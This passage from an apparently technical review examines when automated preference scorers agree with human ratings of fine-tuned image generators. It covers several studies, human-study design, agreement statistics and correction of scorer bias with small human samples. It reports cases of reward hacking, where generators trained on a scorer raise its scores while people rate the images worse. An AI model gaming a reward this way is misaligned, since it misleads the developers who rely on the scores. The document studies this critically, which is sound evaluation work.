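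| Multi-task | PickScore | 0.4908 | 57.6% | 55.1% |
| Multi-task | ImageReward | 0.4822 | 57.4% | 58.7% |

All three fine-tuned models beat the base model on both sets of prompts, according to both ImageReward and people. The predicted win rates were also fairly close, with errors of 1 to 6 points, although five of the six were too high.

ImageReward was less reliable at ranking the fine-tuned models against one another. On the multi-task prompts, it scored the PickScore-trained model highest, but people gave the ImageReward-trained model the higher win rate. On the real users' prompts, it scored the HPS-trained model above the PickScore-trained one, and people again ranked the two the other way. In both cases the gap in ImageReward score was 0.013 or less, which predicts that people would prefer the higher-scored model at most 50.3% of the time. The other four pairs of models had larger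 gaps, and people agreed with ImageReward on all four.

The human ranking is uncertain too. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of prompts for this comparison, but they used 466 user prompts and 90 multi-task prompts for another comparison in the same paper. With one comparison per prompt, the margins of error would be about 5 and 10 percentage points, respectively, so a win rate of 52.9% would be statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

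In another test in the same paper, a scorer picked the best of 64 images instead of training the generator. On the user prompts, ImageReward's picks averaged 1.34 on ImageReward, and PickScore's picks averaged 0.70. Based on that gap, people should choose ImageReward's picks over PickScore's 65% of the time. But the two sets had similar human win rates against the base model's images, 73.3% and 72.2%, so ImageReward evidently overrated its own picks.

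Bram Wallace and colleagues' 2023 study of Diffusion-DPO is the other early case in which people and scorers agreed. People preferred the fine-tuned SDXL to the base model on about 70% of the PartiPrompts set, and the five scorers quoted earlier gave it an average win rate of 65.1%. Diffusion-DPO uses no scorer in training, so the model could not have learned to exploit one. People also agreed with most of the scorers in the DMPO study described earlier.

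### Higher scores and fewer excellent images

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, found the opposite with a stronger generator, FLUX. They fine-tuned it by five methods, all of which took their reward from HPSv2.1. Two of the methods were their own. Direct-Align follows the reward's gradient through early denoising steps as well as late ones, and SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization) also changes the reward.

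Five annotators rated each model's image for each of 500 prompts. They used a four-level scale from "fail" to "excellent" and considered how well the image matched the text, how realistic and detailed it was, and how attractive it looked.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX (base model) | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 67.8% | 5.3% |
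| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 65.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 63.6% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 58.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 66.8% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 66.5% | 29.4% |

The four methods that raised HPSv2.1 all lowered the share of excellent ratings. Across the six models, the rank correlation between HPSv2.1 and that share is −0.93. Only one scorer, GenEval, fell. PickScore and ImageReward were held out of training but also rose for all four methods, so an evaluator who checked them would have seen no sign of the drop in excellent ratings.

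The declines are small, and the five ratings of each image are not independent. DanceGRPO's fall of 1.6 points would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points if the ratings were independent, and about 2.6 if the five annotators always gave identical ratings. DRaFT-LV's fall of 0.6 points is within either margin, so the best reading is that people noticed no clear difference even though the automated scores rose.

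The share of excellent ratings also leaves out most of the scale, so a model with fewer excellent images but more good ones could still win most direct comparisons with the base model. Shen, Li and colleagues say that DanceGRPO can improve aesthetic quality but often makes images too glossy and adds harsh highlights along edges. Its share of excellent ratings for realism fell from 8.2% to 5.3%.

SRPO scores each image twice, with a wanted and an unwanted description added to the prompt:

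reward = score with the wanted description − score with the unwanted description

Suppose an image scores 0.31 when the added word is "realistic" and 0.28 when it is "computer-generated". The reward is the difference, 0.03. A glossy finish that adds 0.02 to both scores leaves the reward unchanged, so training does not favor it.

With this reward, the share of excellent ratings rose to 29.4%, while HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores barely changed. A developer who relied on those two scorers would have concluded that the training had almost no effect. PickScore rose, but it rose just as much for Direct-Align, which people rated below the base model.

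The rise under SRPO is far too large to be due to chance. But Shen, Li and colleagues designed SRPO to make images more realistic, then asked annotators trained by experts to judge realism, among other things. People who want illustrations might rate the same model lower.

### When two training methods are compared

Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary ReFL with their own variant, ImageReFL, which adds noise to a real photograph, has the generator denoise it, and uses the reward's gradient to improve the last step. At generation time, the base model does most of the denoising and the fine-tuned model takes over near the end (for SDXL, the last 5 of 40 steps).

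Two generators were trained on two rewards, and participants then compared a row of ReFL images with a row of ImageReFL images. The "training scorer" column gives the score that each version was trained to raise.

| Generator and training scorer | Training scorer: ReFL / ImageReFL | ImageReward: ReFL / ImageReFL | ImageReFL's human win rate for attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 37.80 / 37.00 | 1.163 / 1.178 | 45.9% |
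| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 23.55 / 23.54 | 0.877 / 0.960 | 73.3% |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 39.31 / 37.00 | 1.475 / 1.519 | 72.3% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 24.71 / 24.60 | 1.382 / 1.423 | 68.8% |

The training scorer rated ReFL higher than ImageReFL in all four cases (once by only 0.01), but people found ImageReFL's images more attractive in three. The conflict is clearest for SDXL trained on HPSv2.1, where ReFL led by 2.31 points. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds on this scale, people should have chosen ReFL's images 91% of the time, but they chose ImageReFL's 72% of the time.

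ImageReward, which was not used in training, scored ImageReFL higher in all four cases, matching people's preference in three. In the fourth, the gap of 0.015 was smaller than the paper's stated error of 0.018. CLIPScore was also higher for ImageReFL in every case. When asked which row matched the text better, people chose ImageReFL every time, by margins of 51.8% to 70.7%.

Twenty participants cast 4,800 votes. If Sorokin and colleagues spread the votes evenly over three questions, four set-ups and two rival methods, each win rate is based on about 200 votes and has a margin of error of 7 points. The 45.9% and the 51.8% could then both reflect an even split. Participants also saw several images at once, so ReFL's rows may have looked less attractive because their images were so similar. A test with one image per prompt might have favoured ImageReFL less. The study didn't include the base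 models, so it can't show whether either method improved on them.

### Models trained on six judges

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested in *MJ-Bench* whether a judge that picks the right image more often also trains a better generator. They fine-tuned six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO, each on the choices of a different judge. People then ranked the six models on 100 prompts for each topic. Chen and colleagues conclude that the human rankings largely agree with the judges' accuracy on their benchmark.

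Their published figures support this for safety but hardly for prompt consistency. The table gives the rank correlation between a judge's accuracy and how highly people ranked the model trained on that judge's choices.

| Topic | Ties left out of accuracy | Ties counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt consistency | 0.31 | −0.14 |
| Safety | 0.83 | 0.20 |

On safety, the judges' accuracies ranged from 41% to 100% when ties were left out, and this wide spread made a clear relationship easier to find. On prompt consistency, people ranked the model trained on HPSv2.1 first, although that scorer had the lowest accuracy of the six when ties counted as errors. When every model used the same seeds, the one trained on Gemini Ultra's choices came first instead.

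The training method can matter more than the judge. In a separate ranking of six models, training on Claude 3 Opus's feedback gave an average rank of 3.00 with DPO and 5.17 with DDPO. Chen and colleagues didn't have the judges score the fine-tuned models or have people compare those models with the base model. Their results therefore help a developer choose a judge for training, but they don't show whether a higher score from that judge means better images.

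### Disagreements without fine-tuning

Two further studies found large gaps between automated scores and human judgments for models that had not been fine-tuned to raise a score. They are only indirect evidence, because they show which problems a scorer can miss but not how often fine-tuning causes them.

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five image-editing models by having each change a picture five times in a row, each time instructing it to show something from a particular country, such as its traditional clothing. Seventeen raters judged pictures of their own countries for image quality and cultural accuracy. By the fifth edit, CLIPScore had risen by 0.7% on average. The paper reports that the human ratings had fallen by 44.2%, though its results for the separate models and countries average about 41%.

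CLIPScore partly tracked the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.42, but an aesthetic predictor did better, at 0.78. People were probably reacting in large part to visible damage, which a text-matching scorer would not be expected to penalize much. The result is stronger evidence against CLIPScore as a measure of human preference than as a measure of prompt consistency.

*Importance-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Models* (Lam, Das and Le, 2026) compares an existing method of pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its weights, with a new one that tries to protect the important parts of the picture. Each method was used to remove 60% of the weights from the image generator PixArt-Σ. People rated the new method's images 3.97 out of 5 on average and the old method's 2.59. CLIPScore was higher for the old method (31.90 against 31.06), while ImageReward was higher for the new one (0.78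 against 0.72).

This comparison used only 20 prompts. On 1,000 prompts at the same level of pruning, the new method had the higher CLIPScore, 31.54 to 31.44, so the apparent disagreement between CLIPScore and people may be due to the small sample. People preferred the new method on all 20 prompts. ImageReward scored it higher on only 10, no better than chance, but its average score was still higher for the new method, so the average hid the errors on individual prompts.

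### What separates agreement from disagreement

The next table collects the paired results for fine-tuned models.

| Comparison | Training target | Scorer result | Human result | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ReFL, against base | HPS, PickScore or ImageReward | ImageReward higher in all 6 cases | Win rates of 53–59% | Not reported | Yes, 6 of 6 |
| The same fine-tuned models, against each other | As above | Order by ImageReward | Order by win rate | Not reported | 4 of 6 pairs |
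| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO, against base | Pick-a-Pic choices | Average win rate of 65% | Win rate of about 70% | PartiPrompts | Yes |
| FLUX with ReFL, DanceGRPO or Direct-Align, against base | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1 up by 0.005–0.009 | Excellent ratings down by 1.4–2.2 points | 500 prompts, 5 raters each | No |
| FLUX with DRaFT-LV, against base | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1 up by 0.007 | No clear change | As above | No |
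| FLUX with SRPO, against base | Difference between two HPSv2.1 scores | HPSv2.1 unchanged | Excellent ratings up by 24.1 points | As above | No |
| ImageReFL against ReFL, by training scorer | HPSv2.1 or PickScore | ImageReFL lower in all 4 cases | ImageReFL preferred in 3 | About 200 votes each | 1 of 4 |
| ImageReFL against ReFL, by held-out ImageReward | As above | ImageReFL higher in all 4 cases | As above | As above | 3 of 4 |

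Scorers matched people's judgments less well when they were also the training target. In the ImageReFL study, the held-out scorer agreed with people three times and the training scorer once. The best-of-64 test also suggests this. But held-out scorers disagreed with people on FLUX, where PickScore and ImageReward rose along with HPSv2.1 while people's ratings fell.

A small gap between two models' scores is weak evidence that the higher-scoring one is better. In the ImageReward and ImageReFL papers together, ImageReward put two fine-tuned models in the wrong order three times, each time with a gap of 0.015 or less. It ordered them correctly whenever the gap was at least 0.017. Larger gaps can also mislead, since ImageReward rose by 0.06 to 0.11 for the four FLUX models that received fewer excellent ratings.

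Scorers also seem more reliable for checking whether a fine-tuned model beats its base than for ranking several fine-tuned models. Xu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but the FLUX results don't. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made many obvious mistakes, so training on almost any sensible reward could help. FLUX had less to correct, and its images differ more from those HPSv2.1 was trained on. The two studies also asked people different questions, so the generator may not explain the difference in results.

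The best evidence on the length of training comes from RAFT, which Xu and colleagues compared with ReFL. In each round the generator made ten images per prompt, ImageReward picked the best, and the generator trained on those. On user prompts, its human win rate against the base model was 49.9% after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They give no ImageReward scores for these versions, so it is unclear whether the score kept rising as the images got worse. Computing time alone doesn't reliably predict human ratings, since DanceGRPO used 480 GPU-hours on FLUX and ReFL 16, with similar human ratings.

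### Which results get published

Most of these human studies come from teams presenting a new method, and in each case the new method does well. Nearly all the failures are by competing methods. ReFL won about 58% of human choices against its base model in the paper that introduced it, but it did worse than its base model in the SRPO paper and lost three of four comparisons in the ImageReFL paper. Xu and colleagues, who introduced ReFL, found that neither RAFT nor another earlier method improved on the base model, although the papers introducing those methods had reported improvements.

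Differences in generators, rewards and questions could explain some of these reversals. Teams may also put less effort into tuning a rival's method. Shen, Li and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT, so the low ratings may partly reflect those versions rather than the methods.

A team whose human study contradicts its scores can change the method, run the study again or leave it out of the paper. Suppose 100 teams raise a score and people would confirm the improvement in 50 cases. If all 50 of those teams publish their human studies but only 10 of the others do, people and scorers will agree in 50 of the 60 published studies, or 83%, when the true rate is 50%. Selection can also make agreement look rarer than it is, because a team proposing a fix for reward hacking needs to show rival methods that suffer from it.

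A developer therefore can't use the number of agreements in the table to estimate how likely it is that a new rise in score reflects a real improvement. The disagreements are still informative, because even one careful case shows that scores can rise while people's ratings fall. All of these cases involve still images, so they don't show how often the same thing happens with video.

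## Designing a human study and combining it with automated scores

A careless human study can mislead as badly as a biased scorer, and published papers often omit the details readers need to judge how carefully a study was run. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers, most from computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen used only automated measures. Of the 20 that used human raters, 18 reported the number of images, but only four reported the number of ratings per image, and none reported how far the raters agreed with one another.

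### Vague questions and hurried raters

Otani and colleagues then ran their own tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. In a pilot, raters scored 100 photographs and 100 generated images from 1 to 5. They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. When general questions and labels were replaced with more specific ones, alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for image quality and from 0.07 to 0.26 for the match with the caption. The two quality figures aren't quite comparable, because the specific version asked whether the picture looked real or AI-generated, which is narrower than asking whether it is good.

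The choice of raters mattered as much. Workers who only had to be adults with a good approval record took a median of 12 seconds per task, and their alpha was about 0.1 on both questions. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" badge took a median of 25 seconds, and their alphas were 0.53 and 0.44. The first group rated real photographs 0.97 points more realistic than Stable Diffusion's images, and the second group rated them 1.93 points more realistic, so inattentive raters can understate a real difference by about half.

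In the main study, three people rated each image for 1,000 captions. The table lists their ratings alongside CLIPScore and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

| Source of images | Match, rated by people | CLIPScore | Realism, rated by people | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.78 | 0.76 | 4.49 | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.35 | 0.78 | 3.09 | 32.19 |
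| LAFITE | 3.73 | 0.82 | 1.77 | 34.46 |
| CogView2 | 3.55 | 0.68 | 2.19 | 29.57 |
| GLIDE | 2.96 | 0.68 | 2.56 | 39.80 |

CLIPScore rated LAFITE above the real photographs, while people rated it more than a point below them. LAFITE was trained with a loss based on CLIP, so this is an early case of a generator learning to score well on the metric used to evaluate it. FID ranked CogView2 first, but people ranked it third of the four generators for realism.

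Otani and colleagues published a reporting template covering the number of captions, ratings and raters, the questions, the raters' qualifications and pay, the interface, and agreement between raters. Some later work uses their advice. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) follows their rating scales, and two benchmarks from November 2026, *TextCanvasBench* (2026) and *KnowVis* (2026), report alpha. These examples don't show how common the practice has become.

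### The design in steps

For a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version, a sound study could run as follows.

1. Draw prompts at random from those that the intended users write. Leave out any prompt that the developer used for training or for choosing settings. If rare kinds of prompt matter, sample each kind separately.
2. Fix the seeds in advance and keep the first image that each model makes, however bad it is.
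3. Hide which model made which image. Remove watermarks and file names, and show both images at the same size.
4. Put the fine-tuned model's image on the left in a random half of the pairs.
5. Ask about prompt consistency and image quality separately. Add a question about overall preference if the claim concerns preference.
6. Allow ties, and decide beforehand how to count them.
7. Have at least three people judge each pair without seeing one another's answers.
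8. Write down the analysis before collecting any ratings.

Otani and colleagues preferred to have people rate images one at a time, because a model may win a comparison only because the other model is weak. They conceded that comparisons are easier for raters and more consistent. When the claim is that people prefer a fine-tuned model's images to those of its base model, comparing the two directly is appropriate. For prompt consistency, raters can also judge yes or no whether each image matches its prompt, which shows how often each model succeeds.

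Asking separate questions about prompt alignment and image quality helps raters keep the two judgments apart. In their study of GenEval, Kamath and colleagues needed to know only whether the image matched the prompt, but they also asked whether it was of good quality so that raters wouldn't mark down a correct image for being ugly. In *DynT2I-Eval*, raters got a checklist of the prompt's contents and an instruction to ignore style.

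A study needs a rule for counting ties because the choice can change the reported win rate. Suppose raters pick the fine-tuned model's image in 120 of 300 pairs, the base model's in 90, and neither in 90. The fine-tuned model's win rate is 55% if a tie counts as half a win, 57% if ties are dropped, and 40% if they count as failures to win. Forbidding ties doesn't avoid the problem. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that the prompts on which all three raters disagreed tended to be ones where both models had produced suitable images.

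If the total number of ratings is fixed, assigning more raters to each pair makes the estimated win rate less precise. With 900 ratings and a win rate near 50%, one rater on each of 900 pairs gives a margin of error of about ±3.3 points. Three raters on each of 300 pairs give about ±4.4 points if votes on the same pair correlate at 0.4. But a study with one rater per pair can't measure agreement between raters, so a reasonable compromise is to use three raters on a random part of the sample and one on the rest.

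The written plan should name the main question, the number of pairs, the tie rule, the reasons for excluding a rater and the statistical test. Without this plan, a developer has many chances to find a favourable result. *Alchemist* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning data, had three trained assessors compare images on relevance, aesthetics, complexity and defects, with a separate significance test for each. If two models were equally good and the four tests were independent, at least one test would be significant at the 5% level 19% of the time. Checking the result after each fifth of the data and stopping at the first significant one also raises the false-positive rate, from 5% to about 14%.

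Registering such a plan publicly makes it more credible. For *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a study of AI coding agents, Li (2026) stored a plan in a private repository before collecting the judges' answers, but concedes that this is weaker evidence than a public record with an independent date.

### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement can look high simply because one answer is common. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 images matches its prompt.

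| | Second rater: match | Second rater: no match |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: match | 88 | 5 |
| First rater: no match | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 images. But each says "match" 93% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% of images. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23

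Kappa is low here because the raters seldom agreed on which images were failures. At least one rater reported a mismatch in 12 images, but both did in only two. If both raters had answered "match" half the time, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A low kappa can therefore mean that failures were rare in the sample, so a paper should report it alongside the raw agreement and the share of each answer.

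Cohen's kappa in this form handles two raters who judge every image. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing ratings:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement comes from pairing all the ratings at random. For the table above, alpha is 0.24. On a rating scale, alpha can also count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With squared differences, ratings of 1 and 5 disagree 16 times as much as ratings of 4 and 5.

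Kamath and colleagues report that all three raters gave the same answer for 85.1% of images, so two randomly chosen raters agreed about 90% of the time. Since people accepted about 83% of the images, chance agreement would be roughly 71% and kappa about 0.65. This is the same raw agreement as in the invented table, but it is much better evidence that the raters were careful.

Alpha describes single ratings, and an average of several ratings is more reliable. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rating, the average of m ratings has reliability m × alpha ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × alpha). In the main study by Otani and colleagues, alpha for how well images matched their captions was 0.48, so the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.73. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, alpha was 0.19, so the average of three ratings has a reliability of only 0.41.

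### Protocols compared

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) compared 26 generators in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM), the largest of these studies in scope, and adopted the rating method of Otani and colleagues.

| Study | Material | People per item | What they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otani and colleagues | 1,000 captions, four generators and real photographs | 3 | Match and realism, each from 1 to 5 |
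| Lee and colleagues | At least 100 images for each quality rated | At least 5 | Separate questions on match, realism, clarity of subject, aesthetics and originality |
| Kamath and colleagues | 553 prompts, eight generators | 3 | Yes or no on match, yes or no on quality |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,000 pairs kept after filtering | 3 | One overall preference on a seven-point scale |
| *TextCanvasBench* | 200 prompts, nine generators | 3 | Four separate ratings for each image |

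HEIM's answer options describe what each rating means, such as "Has a few minor discrepancies", which follows the pilot study's lesson on wording. Human ratings of how well images matched the prompt correlated at 0.42 with CLIPScore, and human ratings of aesthetics correlated at 0.39 with the LAION predictor. HEIM's raters may have worked too quickly, since Lee and colleagues paid $0.02 per answer on the basis of $16 an hour, which allows 4.5 seconds per question. Hu and colleagues instead hired professionals at $85 an hour, who did not know which model had made each image.

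Hu and colleagues' benchmark uses a single overall preference, which suits a test of preference scorers, but a developer who wants to claim better prompt consistency would learn more from the questions Kamath and colleagues asked. *TextCanvasBench* is a good example for the analysis because it calculates uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, so it doesn't treat many ratings of images from one prompt as independent evidence.

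### Error or a difference in taste

The right response to low agreement between raters depends on its cause. *EVALALIGN* (2024) treats the rules for judging faithfulness and prompt match as universal, so its team trained annotators through nine trial rounds until they agreed. This makes sense when the question has a definite answer, such as how many pears are in an image. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) uses a cheaper method, increasing the number of ratings from three to six when they differ by two points or more. But even for prompt match, raters may disagree because the prompt is ambiguous or the instructions don't cover the case, and then the developer needs a clearer rule rather than more ratings.

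When a study asks about preferences, training raters to agree can erase the preferences it is meant to measure. *GENFIG1* (2026) had nine researchers rank figures for scientific papers and found only moderate agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.60. It attributes this partly to some researchers caring more about visual design and others about how much information a figure held. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images, and the ratings for some images had several peaks, which suggests distinct groups of opinion. They had picked captions on which earlier raters disagreed, so such splits may be less common elsewhere.

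A developer can separate rater error from differences in taste by showing some pairs to the same rater twice, with the order reversed the second time. For example, raters might contradict themselves on 10% of repeated pairs, while two different raters disagree on 40%. If everyone had the same taste and made errors at that rate, different raters would also disagree on about 10%. The other 30 percentage points reflect lasting differences between people.

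Majority votes suit questions with a right answer, but they exaggerate the result when tastes differ. If 60% of people prefer the fine-tuned model's image in every pair, a single random rater will choose it 60% of the time, a majority of three raters 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68%. The average share of votes stays at 60% with any number of raters, so it better supports a claim about preference.

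### Correcting 5,000 scores with 300 human ratings

A developer who can't afford to have people rate every pair can have them rate a small sample, use those ratings to measure the scorer's error, and subtract it. Suppose the invented developer enlarges the test to 5,000 pairs and has people rate a random 300. To keep the arithmetic short, each rated pair gets one vote and there are no ties.

| | Scorer picks fine-tuned model | Scorer picks base model | Total |
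|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks fine-tuned model | 150 | 21 | 171 |
| Person picks base model | 54 | 75 | 129 |
| Total | 204 | 96 | 300 |

On the other 4,700 pairs, the scorer picks the fine-tuned model 3,290 times, or 70%.

For each pair, let H be 1 if the person picks the fine-tuned model and 0 otherwise, and let S be the same for the scorer. The aim is to estimate the average of H over all pairs of this kind. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses

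estimate = (average S on unrated pairs) + (average of H − S on rated pairs)

The expected value is E[S] + E[H] − E[S] = E[H], so the scorer's bias cancels, however large it is, but only if the rated pairs are a random sample. On the rated pairs, the person picks the fine-tuned model 57% of the time and the scorer picks it 68% of the time, a difference of 11 points, so the estimate is 70% − 11 points = 59%.

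With n rated and N unrated pairs, the variance is

variance = Var(S) ÷ N + Var(H − S) ÷ n

which gives a 95% margin of ±5.7 points. The 300 human votes alone give 57% with a margin of ±5.6, so the scorer has made the estimate slightly less precise. A later version of the method, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, also set out, avoids this by giving the scorer a weight, λ:

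estimate = (average H on rated pairs) + λ × (average S on unrated pairs − average S on rated pairs)

Both averages in the last bracket estimate the same quantity, so their difference is zero on average and any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. With λ = 0 the formula ignores the scorer, and with λ = 1 it is the first version. The variance is now

variance = Var(H) ÷ n − 2λ × Cov(H, S) ÷ n + λ² × Var(S) × (1 ÷ n + 1 ÷ N)

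where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far H and S rise together. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = Cov(H, S) ÷ ((1 + n ÷ N) × Var(S))

In the example, the covariance is 150 ÷ 300 − 0.57 × 0.68 = 0.1124 and Var(S) is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176. The weight is 0.1124 ÷ (1.064 × 0.2176) = 0.49, and

estimate = 57% + 0.49 × (70% − 68%) = 58%

The 95% interval runs from about 53% to 63%. People do seem to prefer the fine-tuned model's images, but by a much smaller margin than the scorer's 70% would imply. The uncorrected interval, 68.6% to 71.2% on all 5,000 pairs, is much narrower and does not contain the corrected estimate.

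*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested PPI and another correction, DSL, on four sets of short texts. On average, both came closer to the full expert result than a few expert labels alone did. DSL usually did better than PPI but was less consistent. The paper notes that it treats expert labels as the truth, and no correction of this kind can remove the human raters' own bias.

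Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of item on which automated ratings predict human ones poorly. If the developer sends portraits to human raters at twice the rate of landscapes, each rated portrait must count half as much in the average as each rated landscape. The developer should set these rates in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods assume earlier results don't influence which comparisons people see next.

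### How many human ratings a scorer can save

The example's 4,700 extra scores were worth surprisingly little. They made 300 human votes as informative as about 386. More scores would hardly help, because Dorner and colleagues show that the gain can't exceed

maximum gain = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between H and S. In the example ρ² is 0.24, so even an unlimited number of scored pairs would be worth at most 1.31 times the human votes. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate for yes-or-no scores from a random sample, unless it also models how the scores depend on the prompts.

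If people split evenly between the two models and the scorer errs equally often in each direction, ρ is 2 × (agreement rate) − 1. The benchmark rates reported earlier would then give modest gains. HPSv3, with 60.2% agreement on recent images, could increase the effective size of a human sample by 4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 75.1%, by 34%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used a judge that agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between language models, which would give an increase of about 16%. Doubling the effective sample size would require an agreement rate of about 85%.

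The best-known result in Dorner and colleagues' paper limits how many human labels a judge can save. If the judge's agreement rate with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true score, then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The condition makes sense for a very good model. If people accept 95% of a generator's images, a program that always answered "yes" would agree with them 95% of the time, so a judge with 90% agreement adds limited information. If people accept 90% of images and a judge accepts a random 90%, they agree 82% of the time, but ρ is zero, so the judge saves no human labels.

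For a win rate, the "true score" is the share of pairs that people award to the fine-tuned model. This is often below the agreement rate, as in the example (about 58% against 75%). The cap of two then doesn't apply, but the formula with ρ still does. Dorner and colleagues list other exceptions. A judge can save more when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Counting objects in an image may be such a case. A judge's probabilities also carry more information than its yes-or-no answers. In tests on language models, however, the possible gain from yes-or-no judgments exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

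Li extended the analysis to comparisons between an old and a new version of a system, in which a judge and a human each mark both versions' outputs as right or wrong. If the judge errs at the same rates on both versions, and their outcomes and the judge's errors vary equally,

gain for the difference − 1 = (gain for one version − 1) × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − rₑ)

Here r is the correlation between the two versions' true outcomes across tasks, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. With r = 0.6 and rₑ = 0.2, a judge that helps as much as adding 50% more labels when scoring one version helps only as much as adding 25% more when estimating the difference between versions. In Li's data on coding agents, adding a judge to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%, equivalent to about 11% more labels. Base and fine-tuned generators also tend to succeed on the same prompts,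 so a developer comparing how often each follows its prompts should expect the judge's benefit to shrink similarly.

### Why old ratings don't carry over

Developers may hope to save more by measuring a scorer's errors once, on the base model, and applying the correction to every later version. Suppose 70% of both models' images truly match their prompts, and the scorer accepts 90% of the good images from either model. It wrongly accepts 30% of the base model's bad images but 40% of the fine-tuned model's, because their polish hides the mistakes. The raw scores are 72% and 75%, a false gain of 3 points. The standard correction, with the base model's error rates, gives the fine-tuned model

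(0.75 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 75%

against a true 70%. The false gain has grown to 5 points, because the correction divides the difference in the scorer's errors by 0.6.

Li found the same effect with real judges. Correcting the scores with error rates measured on the older coding agent raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of that increase may be noise, since the correction also magnifies sampling error. Coding agents differ from image generators, but training a generator on a scorer gives even more reason to expect the scorer's errors to change. The outputs that people rate therefore have to come from the two models being compared.

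### When there is no human study

Developers can afford a human study more often than they might think. Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 for each two-question task. At that rate, three ratings for each of 300 pairs would cost $45 before fees. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, whose raters judged whole sets of images, paid $0.50 per annotation, so the same number of ratings would cost $450. A developer with no budget can ask a few colleagues who haven't seen the models' output to judge 100 pairs blind. The margin of error would be about ±10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a badly wrong scorer.

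Adding more automated judges is a poor replacement for a human study. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on questions about how sentences relate. Their errors were so correlated that the panel was worth only 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed about 2.6. These figures may differ for judges of images.

A developer can also assume limits on the scorer's error rates and calculate the lowest human win rate consistent with them. Suppose the scorer picks the fine-tuned model at most 90% of the time when people prefer it, and at most 40% of the time when they don't. A scorer win rate of 70% then implies a human win rate of at least (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40) = 60%. If the second limit is really 55%, the minimum falls to 43%, which no longer shows that people prefer the fine-tuned model. *Noisy but Valid*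 (2026) warns that tests based on such limits can produce too many false positives when the limits are wrong. Without human ratings of these two models' images, a developer has little basis for choosing the limits.

A developer in this position can still publish the result if they name the scorer and state that nobody checked the result against human judgments. For the original test, they could accurately write: "HPSv3 scored the fine-tuned model's image higher on 70% of 500 prompts (95% interval 66–74%). We did not test whether people prefer these images or find them closer to the prompts." The title and abstract need the same restriction, so they can use "raises HPSv3 scores" but not "improves human preference alignment."
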